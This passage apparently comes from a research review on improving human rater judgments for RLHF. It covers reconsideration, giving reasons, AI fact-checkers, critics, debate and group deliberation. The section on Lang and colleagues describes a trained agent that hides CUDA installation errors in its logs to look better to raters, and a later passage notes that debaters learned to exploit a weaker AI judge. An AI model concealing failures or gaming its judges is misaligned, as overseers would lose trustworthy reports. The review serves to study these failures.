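Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies across different forms of a question fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4% by the end. Circular preferences, like the rater's with A, B and C, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of the consistent choices that the researchers invited them to reconsider, so they weren't changing answers simply because someone had asked.

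The students may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, but the results for one rule suggest that this doesn't fully explain their choices. Roughly, the rule was that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that could have happened but didn't. The students kept breaking it however often they reconsidered.

Part of the improvement had also worn off when the students returned for the second session and answered the questions afresh. This suggests that a second look corrects verdicts more than it trains raters, so a rating company would have to make it a regular part of the work.

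Pointing out a specific conflict may also help more than just letting people revise their answers. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman, who let people revise some of their choices between gambles without pointing out what was wrong. The revisions closed about a quarter of the gap to full consistency on the measure used, though the possible gain was limited because people couldn't revise every choice.

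In an experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto, included in the same review, people made a choice at once but could change it during the next twenty seconds. Their first choices showed the attraction effect, in which adding an obviously inferior version of one option makes that option more popular, but their final choices didn't. A rater who sees a good answer beside a worse version of it might be open to the same effect, and a twenty-second window for revision is short enough to try. The experiment didn't test whether longer delays, such as a night's sleep, improve ratings.

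All this assumes that the inconsistent choices were mistakes. To find out whether people saw them that way, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Accepting a rule meant letting it make some choices for them, with money at stake. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and deliberately silly opposites of those rules about 10%.

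Participants later made choices for themselves, and the researchers pointed out any that broke a rule the participants had accepted. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction alone in just over a third.

In 2026, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these results and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They again found that people wanted to follow the rules, but found good evidence that people saw violations as mistakes for only two of the six, including the one about A, B and C. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

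Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly rules had made the standard ones look better by comparison. They left out the silly rules, let people reconsider all the relevant choices instead of only the contradictory ones, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the standard rules. Among the violations they could clearly classify, nearly 70% were intentional and about 30% were mistakes.

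One of their pairs of gambles shows why someone might break a rule on purpose. Both gambles gave a 20% chance of €30, but the first had better odds overall because it gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. However, the same draw that paid €30 in the second gamble paid nothing in the first, so a person who hates regret may choose the second despite its slightly worse odds. Calling that choice an error because of the odds would miss the reason for it.

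If a company asks raters to reconsider only the verdicts that break its guidelines, they will soon learn which answer it wants. It would do better to ask them to reconsider some verdicts that fit the guidelines too, make it just as easy to keep a verdict as to change it, and ask raters who keep an unusual verdict why they did. Asking why matters most when raters are supposed to tell the company something it doesn't know.

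Even then, a second look for contradictions won't catch a rater who always prefers the more flattering answer.

### When explaining a choice makes it worse

People sometimes judge better when they have to write down their reasons first. In studies reviewed by Benjamin and colleagues, people often chose differently depending on whether a question described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Writing down reasons before choosing removed this difference in one experiment and reduced it in others.

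But giving reasons can also lead people away from what they like. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students rated some posters and then chose one to take home. The posters were two art prints, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and three humorous pictures of animals, according to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013). Before choosing, half the students explained why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others explained why they had chosen their degree subject.

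Of the students who wrote about their degrees, 95% took an art print. Those who wrote about the posters were more likely to take a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Both groups had to stop and explain something, so the lower satisfaction seems to have come from analysing the posters rather than from the extra time.

Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. It is easier to explain why a caption is funny than why water lilies are nice to look at every morning. The students then chose according to those reasons, which were a poor guide to what they would enjoy.

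Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had earlier found something similar with strawberry jams and college courses. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion than those who didn't. The jam study had only 49 students, though the course study had 243. Expert opinion may not be the right standard for which jam a student likes. The poster study's follow-up is more persuasive because the students who analysed their reasons were themselves less happy with their posters. But Wilson took part in all of these studies, so an independent repeat of the poster experiment would be more useful than another result from the same group.

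If the effect carries over to AI outputs, its importance will depend on what raters are judging. Asking raters to name the line where a program fails makes it harder for them to skip checking the code. But a rater who has to explain why one eulogy is better than another may choose the one with more anecdotes or a clearer structure, because those are easy to mention. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to supply features that raters can cite, whether or not the family would want them in the eulogy.

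For matters of taste, a company can ask for the judgment first and the reasons afterwards, so that searching for reasons can't change the judgment. It could also test whether the order matters by having a random half of its users explain their preferences before choosing, then asking all users a few weeks later how they feel about their choices.

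## Giving raters more information and AI assistance

More time to think wouldn't have given the shopper from the first section the specification sheet she needed. Raters are often in her position, because an AI system may have read web pages, run commands or searched files that they never see. Showing them everything seldom helps, since the record of one task can run to thousands of lines, so someone or something has to choose what they see. This may be the developer, a search engine, a critic model or two models arguing against each other. If none of them does it, the rated system chooses by default. In the experiments so far, the amount of material mattered less than who chose it and whether it came with a conclusion.

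### What the rated system leaves in view

Raters without other help judge a system by what it leaves behind, such as a reply, a log or a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how training affects a system in that situation.

In this model, the rater sees only some observations of what happened. She uses them to form a belief about what probably happened and works out how good that would be on average. She tends to prefer the output with the higher average. Ordinary RLHF treats her verdicts as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good each output *looks* to her, and training maximises that apparent value.

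Lang and colleagues then define two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. They average both over everything a system does, and use them to define two failures by comparison with the system that would truly be best:

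- In *deceptive inflation*, the trained system has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. It makes its results look better than they are.
- In *overjustification*, the trained system has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. It sacrifices results to look good, like a PhD student who fills the weekly hour with his supervisor with details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

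They prove that the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: what happened fully determines what the rater sees, training produces a system that isn't truly best, and the truly best system wouldn't have earned the top rating.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a program that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1 point to the user, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. If CUDA fails, the total is −4 when the log records the error and −5 when the agent suppresses the error message, because the user also dislikes the concealment. CUDA installs successfully half the time.

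When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values that log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
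| Tries CUDA and hides any error | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. This looks a point better than honesty and is really half a point worse.

Telling raters to be more suspicious works in this case only if they come to think that a silent log conceals a failure more than five times out of six. Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values the log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it accurately, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues show that whenever CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion gets the agent to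 stop when it should.

The rater needs a record that the agent can't edit, such as a separate list of which commands failed. One line of that list would settle the question, which even a longer log from the agent might not do. The longer log could also be a failure in itself. In another of their examples, the agent learns to print pages of detail that the user doesn't want, because the detail proves that an installation worked.

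Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem during training by giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater believes. In four test cases with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF chose badly every time, while the corrected version chose well in three, one of which they attributed to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so the algorithm couldn't infer from the ratings which the user preferred. Companies don't have an exact description of their raters' beliefs, so giving raters the missing fact is usually the better plan. The theory also leaves out the even more direct problem of an AI that reports the outcome itself, such as a system that manages someone's savings and reports its own gains.

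### Evidence without a verdict

Search results are an obvious thing to give raters because they aren't produced to favor a particular rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared them with more elaborate help. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied out relevant quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

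Over all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. These are the sentences a company would most want people to check, so the researchers tested the different kinds of help on them. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72, spreading previous participants evenly across the groups. One group got no help from the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web.

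| What raters saw | Effect where the fact-checker's verdict was right | Effect where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | None | None |
| Search results and quotes | Better | None |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two full sets of output, one for each verdict | None | None |

Only the raters given search results and quotes did significantly better overall than those without help. They were right 73.3% of the time, a gain of about four points. They never saw the fact-checker's verdict, but when it was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than the others.

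Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but their accuracy fell so much when it was wrong that the overall gain disappeared. This happened even though the display included a warning that the verdict could be mistaken.

In the display that helped raters, the fact-checking model wrote the queries and picked the quotes, so the search wasn't neutral. Raters who saw only the search results gained nothing. The model's selection was useful here as long as raters drew the conclusion themselves. But the researchers had trained this model to check facts. If a company trained it to win raters' agreement instead, it could learn which quotes persuade, and even a genuine quote can mislead if it leaves out a retraction in the next sentence.

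The benefit also faded. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than they were with no help. A company that tests an assistant once, on new raters, could keep using it long after it has started to do harm. A small group of raters working without help would reveal this.

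Part of the practical gain came from choosing which sentences to give to people. When the researchers used the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote of raters with quotes elsewhere, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Other companies should probably expect less, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, and some of the raters with quotes had practised in earlier rounds.

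### A single critic or adviser

A critic model looks for faults in an output and writes them down for the rater. In their review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a critic from 2024, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also mention a trade-off between catching more faults and avoiding invented ones.

An invented fault does little harm if the rater can check it. She can test a claim like "this function fails on an empty list" in a minute, but "this answer overlooks important context" may lower her rating even though she has no way to test it.

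Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far such arguments can move people even on questions of common sense. For each of 100 questions, a language model, GPT-4o, wrote one argument for and one against the accepted answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The accepted answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. The arguments contained no new evidence about the case and only pointed to circumstances that might or might not hold.

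People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The averages below combine the two equally large sets of questions.

| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Arguing against an accepted answer lowered its rating by more than a point. Arguing for one also lowered its rating slightly, perhaps because people wonder why something obvious needs defending. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so comparisons among the other three columns are more reliable. In those columns, accepted answers still scored nearly a point lower with an argument against them than with one in their favor.

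Some of this movement may be reasonable, since an argument can remind a rater of something she overlooked. But the direction depended on which argument she was given, and a model that writes its own justification will always give her the favorable one.

An AI adviser can mislead people even when it cites real sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied disputed claims about COVID-19. They gave an AI adviser reference material to cite and told it which side to argue, which was the true side about half the time. People judged a claim, questioned the adviser over three rounds, and judged the claim again. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the average hides large shifts in both directions. When people started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, 74.7% of them changed to the right answer. When they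 started out right and the adviser argued for the falsehood, only 49.3% stayed right.

So people followed a truthful adviser more often than a misleading one, but the difference was far too small to be reassuring. If a company gives raters a single well-sourced case for an answer, many of them will probably accept the answer even when it is wrong.

### Two models on opposite sides

In debate, two models defend different answers and a judge decides between them, so no single model chooses all the arguments the judge sees. Supporters hope that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one through several rounds of questioning.

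Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests, which gave mixed results. Short debates didn't help people with the long reading test described in the previous section. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the same setup, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when the judge had all the text the debaters had, debate didn't reliably beat a judge who answered the question without it. Much of debate's value may therefore come from giving the judge missing facts, with an opponent who can object if a debater misrepresents them.

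Rahman and colleagues ran debates on the same kind of COVID-19 claims, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. People whose general views on COVID-19 matched the scientific mainstream went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. People with sceptical views also improved, but for them debate's 4.7-point advantage over a single adviser could easily be due to chance.

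This comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is right. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that people would have reached about 84% accuracy with an adviser who always argued for the truth, and about 38% with one who never did. The single adviser would match the debate if it were right about 70% of the time, assuming people trusted a better adviser no more than they trusted this one. Many AI systems are right more often than that on routine questions, where one adviser may be enough, but they may not be on questions hard enough to need a person. Google DeepMind's fact-checker, for instance, was right only 60.5% of the time on the sentences it was least confident about.

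Carro and colleagues' own experiments, published this month, used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

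The gain from debate looks larger than it is. The judges began below 50% on questions with two options, so if the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The remaining 7.6 points are better evidence that they learned something. The single-adviser group began close to 50%, so guessing would have changed its accuracy little. The paper also reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

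A company might use weaker AI models to judge the debates to save money. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one such judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance.

In Google DeepMind's study, debate didn't help people. Raters read two long cases side by side, with about twice as much text as in any other display, and couldn't question either. They spent about four minutes on each sentence they rated, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could ask questions. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the text, and add that they hadn't trained their model to argue both sides.

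Palta and colleagues' last column suggests another risk, which is that two equally fluent arguments can make a settled question look open. When people saw arguments on both sides, the gap between accepted and wrong answers shrank by about a third. Debate probably suits questions that raters often get wrong and on which each debater can point to something raters can check. For a fact that most raters know, it may only create doubt.

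The debaters in these studies also hadn't learned from their judges' verdicts. In RLHF they would, and they could learn to make whatever arguments win. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI model that judged them. In another 2026 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, debate reduced exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Any such method may become less reliable as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate was the most successful at a fixed gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

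### When the developer steers the judgment

Developers influence ratings even without an AI assistant, because they write the question, train the raters and design the screen. Every RLHF algorithm assumes some rule by which people turn their values into preferences, and researchers usually try to find a rule that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead deliberately tried to influence people to express preferences that fit the rule an algorithm already assumes.

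The researchers studied two main rules. Under *partial return*, people prefer whichever sequence of events earned more. Under *regret*, they prefer whichever sequence contained better decisions. Someone following the first rule would prefer winning a lottery to losing one, while someone following the second would consider buying the ticket a mistake either way. The researchers taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points, then asked them to compare short stretches of different routes.

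In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed either the points each route had earned (partial return) or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones (regret). Nobody told people to use these numbers, but their preferences moved significantly towards whichever rule the numbers matched. In another experiment, with ten people per group, training people to apply a rule also moved their preferences towards it. When people then judged a different game, training had a clear effect only for partial return, perhaps because regret takes more effort to calculate.

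Changing the wording of the question had less predictable effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved preferences slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move people towards a third rule instead moved them significantly towards regret. With only nine or ten people per group, the size of these effects is uncertain.

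The algorithm usually learned better routes from the steered preferences. But when people were trained on partial return, it learned relatively poor behavior from them even though they followed the rule well, so raters can do what a developer wants and still make the trained system worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could partly check this because they had taught everyone what each event in the game was worth, but nobody has such a scoring table for eulogies. If a developer changes "Which eulogy do you prefer?" to "Which has the clearer structure?", raters may adopt a standard they wouldn't have chosen. Showing an automatic quality score beside each eulogy could have the same effect, even if the instructions never mention the score.

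This kind of steering is fine when raters are extending the designers' judgment, since the designers are entitled to explain what they want. It is much harder to defend when the raters' own judgment is supposed to have authority, because the company would then be determining the answers it claims to collect from them.

### Informing raters or replacing them

Deferring to an AI can make raters more accurate. Google DeepMind's fact-checker beat individual raters by more than 12 points overall, so a rater who copied all its verdicts would have scored better than one who worked alone. But if raters only copy verdicts, the company might as well use the fact-checker alone. Copied verdicts are dangerous when they are mistaken for an independent check. If three raters accept the same wrong verdict, their agreement looks like strong evidence. A model in training can also exploit the assistant's mistakes,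 in addition to the raters' own.

Before adopting an assistant, a company can adapt the known-answer test from the second section to include many questions that the assistant gets wrong. One group of raters judges each question without help and then again with the assistant's material, while a control group judges twice without help. The company then counts separately how many verdicts the assistant's material changed from wrong to right and how many it changed from right to wrong.

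An average can hide the second number, as it did with Rahman and colleagues' single adviser.

Asking raters for their own verdict before they see AI advice may make them less dependent on it. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on the advice when they had to decide first. This can't be enough by itself, though, because people in Rahman and colleagues' study also gave their own verdict first, and half of those who were right still changed it when an adviser argued for a falsehood.

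For questions without a known answer, the company can vary who selects the material. It might give one random group of raters a critic's objections to a eulogy, and another group a different critic's praise. If the verdicts follow the material, the critics are deciding the rating, and the company could limit the assistant to checking names and dates.

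## Having raters discuss before they decide

Raters can also get facts and objections from each other. One may have read the last page of a contract that the others skimmed, and another may know that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. But discussion can also change verdicts for reasons unrelated to the output, because most people don't like being the only one who disagrees.

Structured deliberation is a fixed procedure that tries to spread the facts and limit the pressure:

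1. Each rater judges the output alone and writes down the main reason.
2. The company puts raters who disagreed in touch with each other.
3. They read each other's reasons and argue about them, usually in a text chat.
4. Each rater judges the output again in private, and is free to keep the first verdict.
5. The company combines the second verdicts and keeps a record of how they split.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, recommends much the same order for expert annotators, based on experience rather than an experiment. Its workflow saves money by reopening only selected items after the main round of annotation. Deadlocks go to a neutral expert so that whoever argues longer doesn't win. A company that discusses only disputed items will miss the mistakes that all its raters made, so it should also discuss a few items on which they agreed.

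The last step matters because of how reward models learn. Suppose five raters split three to two in favor of answer A. A reward model usually converts the difference *d* between two answers' scores into a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that a rater prefers the first. A difference of about 0.4 gives 60%, which matches the split. If the company makes the raters agree and records a unanimous verdict for A, no difference is large enough to fit that record exactly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The chatbot is then trained towards answers like A much more strongly than the raters' opinions justified.

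Each option in setting up the discussion has something in its favor:

| Choice | In favor of the first option | In favor of the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs or larger groups | Cheaper, and a silent rater is easy to notice | More facts and more starting points |
| Anonymous or named raters | Junior raters can contradict senior ones more easily | Raters can tell who knows the subject |
| Consensus required or optional | Raters have to sort out misunderstandings | Dissenters don't have to pretend |
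| Moderator or none | Someone can draw out quiet raters and restrain loud ones | Lower cost, and no moderator to steer the verdict |

Some of these choices combine well. For example, a chat can hide names but show that one of the raters is a pharmacist.

Requiring consensus can make ratings look much better than they are. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three PhD students judged 43 suggestions for improving websites, first alone and then after a debate that aimed at consensus. They changed nine labels, and their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the debate aimed at agreement, we can't tell from the higher figure whether the nine new labels were more accurate than the old ones.

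### Questions with a right answer

The best evidence for discussion comes from tasks with one right answer, where a rater can show the others why it is right. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), online workers read a sentence and decided whether it supported the claim that someone had lived in a particular place. Official guidelines determined the right answer, but they were harder to apply than they sound. For instance, holding national office proved that someone lived in the country, but holding office in a city didn't prove that they lived there.

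The workers first answered alone and wrote a justification. The system then paired people with opposing answers in a chat, where they could question each other, cite the guidelines and change their minds. In a comparison group, each worker instead read someone else's justification for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. Average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points in the chat group and by 6.8 points in the comparison group.

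A chat took 225 seconds on average and a one-shot reconsideration took 14, so some of the advantage may have come from extra time to think. The study was also small, with 38 people in the chat condition, 12 in the one-shot condition and 23 questions. In a second task, a word game with seven to ten possible answers per question, chats raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%. That task had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen questions for which expert testers agreed on one best answer.

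Chen and colleagues paid 50 cents for each chat on the sentence task and 5 cents for each reconsideration. They suggest saving discussion for difficult test questions and high-stakes decisions, since a company that needs ordinary training data may do better to buy more labels that are less accurate. This is good advice when the errors are random, but more labels won't remove a bias that the raters share.

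A logic puzzle illustrates how discussion can correct a shared mistake. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The right answer is A and 7, but people commonly choose A and 4. The 7 would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back, whereas the 4 can't break it whatever is on the back.

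*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collected 500 chats in which groups of two to five people discussed this puzzle after each person had answered it alone. Only 11% of the first answers were right, compared with 33% of those given after the discussion. Voting would have made the results worse, because if three people each have an 11% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 3% of the time. In a chat, one person who understands why the 7 matters can explain it to the others. People were also working out the answer together, since in 43.8% of the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had started with one.

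Everyone in the dataset took part in a chat, so we can't tell how many would have solved the puzzle by trying again alone. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) reports that 64% of groups scored higher after discussion and about 18% scored lower, when partly right answers earned credit.

Larger groups improved more than pairs, but the number of people may not be the reason. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) found that groups gained more when their members began with more varied answers. Once the researchers accounted for this variety, group size added almost nothing to their ability to predict how much a group would improve. They hadn't assigned people to groups by their answers, so the variety may not have caused the improvement. Still, bringing together raters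 who disagree costs no more than picking them at random, and seems more promising than adding a fourth or fifth person. In the 100 groups that Shao examined, about a fifth of the participants never posted a message.

### Questions without one

A rater can point to the 7, and the others can check the reasoning themselves. Raters can't settle whether a eulogy is too sentimental in this way, so the outcome depends more on which arguments sound strong.

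In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied the effect of discussion using more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favored before discussion. The researchers call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

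Sunstein and colleagues report in the same study that when the jurors judged punishment on a rating scale instead of in dollars, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This resembles group polarization, in which a group that already leans one way moves further that way after talking. Psychologists usually explain polarization in two ways. Members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor, and they may also shift toward what the group seems to approve of. Having raters give a second rating in private reduces the social pressure, but the company has to invite people from both sides to keep the arguments from being one-sided.

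The juries gave joint verdicts, so part of the shift may reflect the need to settle on one award rather than a real change of mind. It's also hard to call the higher awards mistakes when nobody knows the right amount. But the result depended partly on which side was easier to argue, and that should worry a company. Raters who discuss whether a request is harmful may find "someone could get hurt" easier to defend than "probably nobody will". If so, their harm ratings would rise after discussion, and a chatbot trained on them would refuse more requests. Nobody in the jury study rated a chatbot, but a company could check for this by comparing ratings of plainly harmless requests before and after discussion.

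Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic. According to *Punitive Damages*, a later book on this research, juries tended to agree about how bad the defendant's conduct was, but their awards were unpredictable. Raters will probably find it easier to compare two outputs, or to use a short scale with a description of each point, than to choose a number with no upper limit.

Deliberative polls take more care over who talks and what they hear. The political scientist James Fishkin designed them to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it, which is close to a reflective judgment. A random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire and reads balanced briefing material. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, put questions to experts who disagree, and then fill in the questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks the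 groups for a joint verdict. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

Participants read, listen to experts and talk to each other, so a change in their answers doesn't show how much the talking contributed. Citizens' assemblies are similar but usually end in joint recommendations. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarised, and decisions better or worse.

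A poll like this is far too slow for rating individual outputs. It makes more sense for questions where the raters are supposed to have authority, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. The company could write the results, including any remaining disagreements, into its guidelines, which ordinary raters could then apply.

### Learning or giving in

A rater who changes her verdict after a discussion may have learned something, or she may have decided that three people can't all be wrong. Keeping the second rating private makes it easier for her to hold out, but she still knows what the others think. To find out how much the reasons matter, a company can randomly divide raters into four groups before they judge again:

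- One group sees only how other raters voted.
- One sees only the other raters' reasons, with no count of the votes.
- One has the full discussion.
- One gets nothing new.

If the votes alone change as many verdicts as the full discussion, in the same direction, the arguments probably aren't contributing much. When questions have known answers, the company should also count corrections and new mistakes separately, as it would when testing an AI assistant.

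Asking raters what changed their minds also helps. The company can check an answer like "I hadn't noticed that clause 9 cancels the refund", but not "the others made good points". Chen and colleagues read their transcripts of the sentence task and attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what the question meant. But bad arguments can also convince people, and someone who is only being polite can look convinced in a transcript.

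A third check is to have the raters judge the same outputs again a few weeks later, alone and without seeing the old chat. Like the repeat test in the second section, this needs a control group, in this case raters who had no discussion. If many raters go back to their first verdicts, they may only have been giving in during the discussion, although some may have forgotten a good argument.

Raters who learned a general lesson should also do better on new questions. In the sentence task, workers who had taken part in chats got 73.9% of the follow-up questions right, compared with 69.3% after one-shot arguments and 66.7% with neither. With only four questions per person, these differences could easily be due to chance, so a company shouldn't count on discussion to train its raters.

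Three verdicts given after a discussion are weaker evidence than three independent ones, even when everyone has learned something. Chen and colleagues' workers reused arguments from earlier partners in 16% of the sentence-task chats that reached the right answer. A persuasive mistake could spread through a pool of raters in the same way. Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy in the card puzzle. When Shao included silent members' last choices, 24 of the 100 groups ended in full agreement, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one.

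Discussion among raters makes it harder for a model in training to exploit them in some ways. If one rater in five can find a fault and explain it, the group may lower the model's rating, whereas a majority vote without discussion would have overlooked the fault. But the model could also learn to supply arguments that a satisfied rater can repeat to the doubters. The experiments on sentences, card puzzles and juries didn't involve training a chatbot on verdicts given after discussion, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

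### Letting an AI draft the consensus

An AI can also join the discussion by looking for a position the raters share. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the best combined score.

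There is more than one way to combine the scores. Suppose four of five people would give one draft a 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give a blander draft a 5. A utilitarian rule picks the draft with the highest average score, which is the first (5.8 compared with 5). A Rawlsian rule picks the draft with the highest minimum score, which is the second (5 compared with 1).

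Bakker and colleagues combined people's scores by raising each score to the power 1 − α, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1 / (1 − α). When α is 0, this gives the ordinary average, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest score. When people rated statements chosen under different rules, the researchers found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest rating. Perhaps the drafts were too similar for the rule to matter.

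People preferred the system's statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65% of the time. When the system left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so the statements depended on what people had written.

Still, an example the researchers chose at random makes the method look less appealing. Two of three participants were largely content with current speed limits, while the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The statement called current limits appropriate and proposed educating drivers about fuel and pollution. It kept the third participant's reasons but used them to support the opposite conclusion. A company that kept only this statement would not know that someone had wanted lower limits.

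Tessler and colleagues developed the idea into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants privately write their opinions, rank the AI's draft statements and criticise the winner, which the AI then revises. In one experiment, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, and the comparison left out the criticism stage. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

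The criticism stage seems useful. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time, and in a further experiment, revisions based on the criticisms ranked higher than revisions that did not use them.

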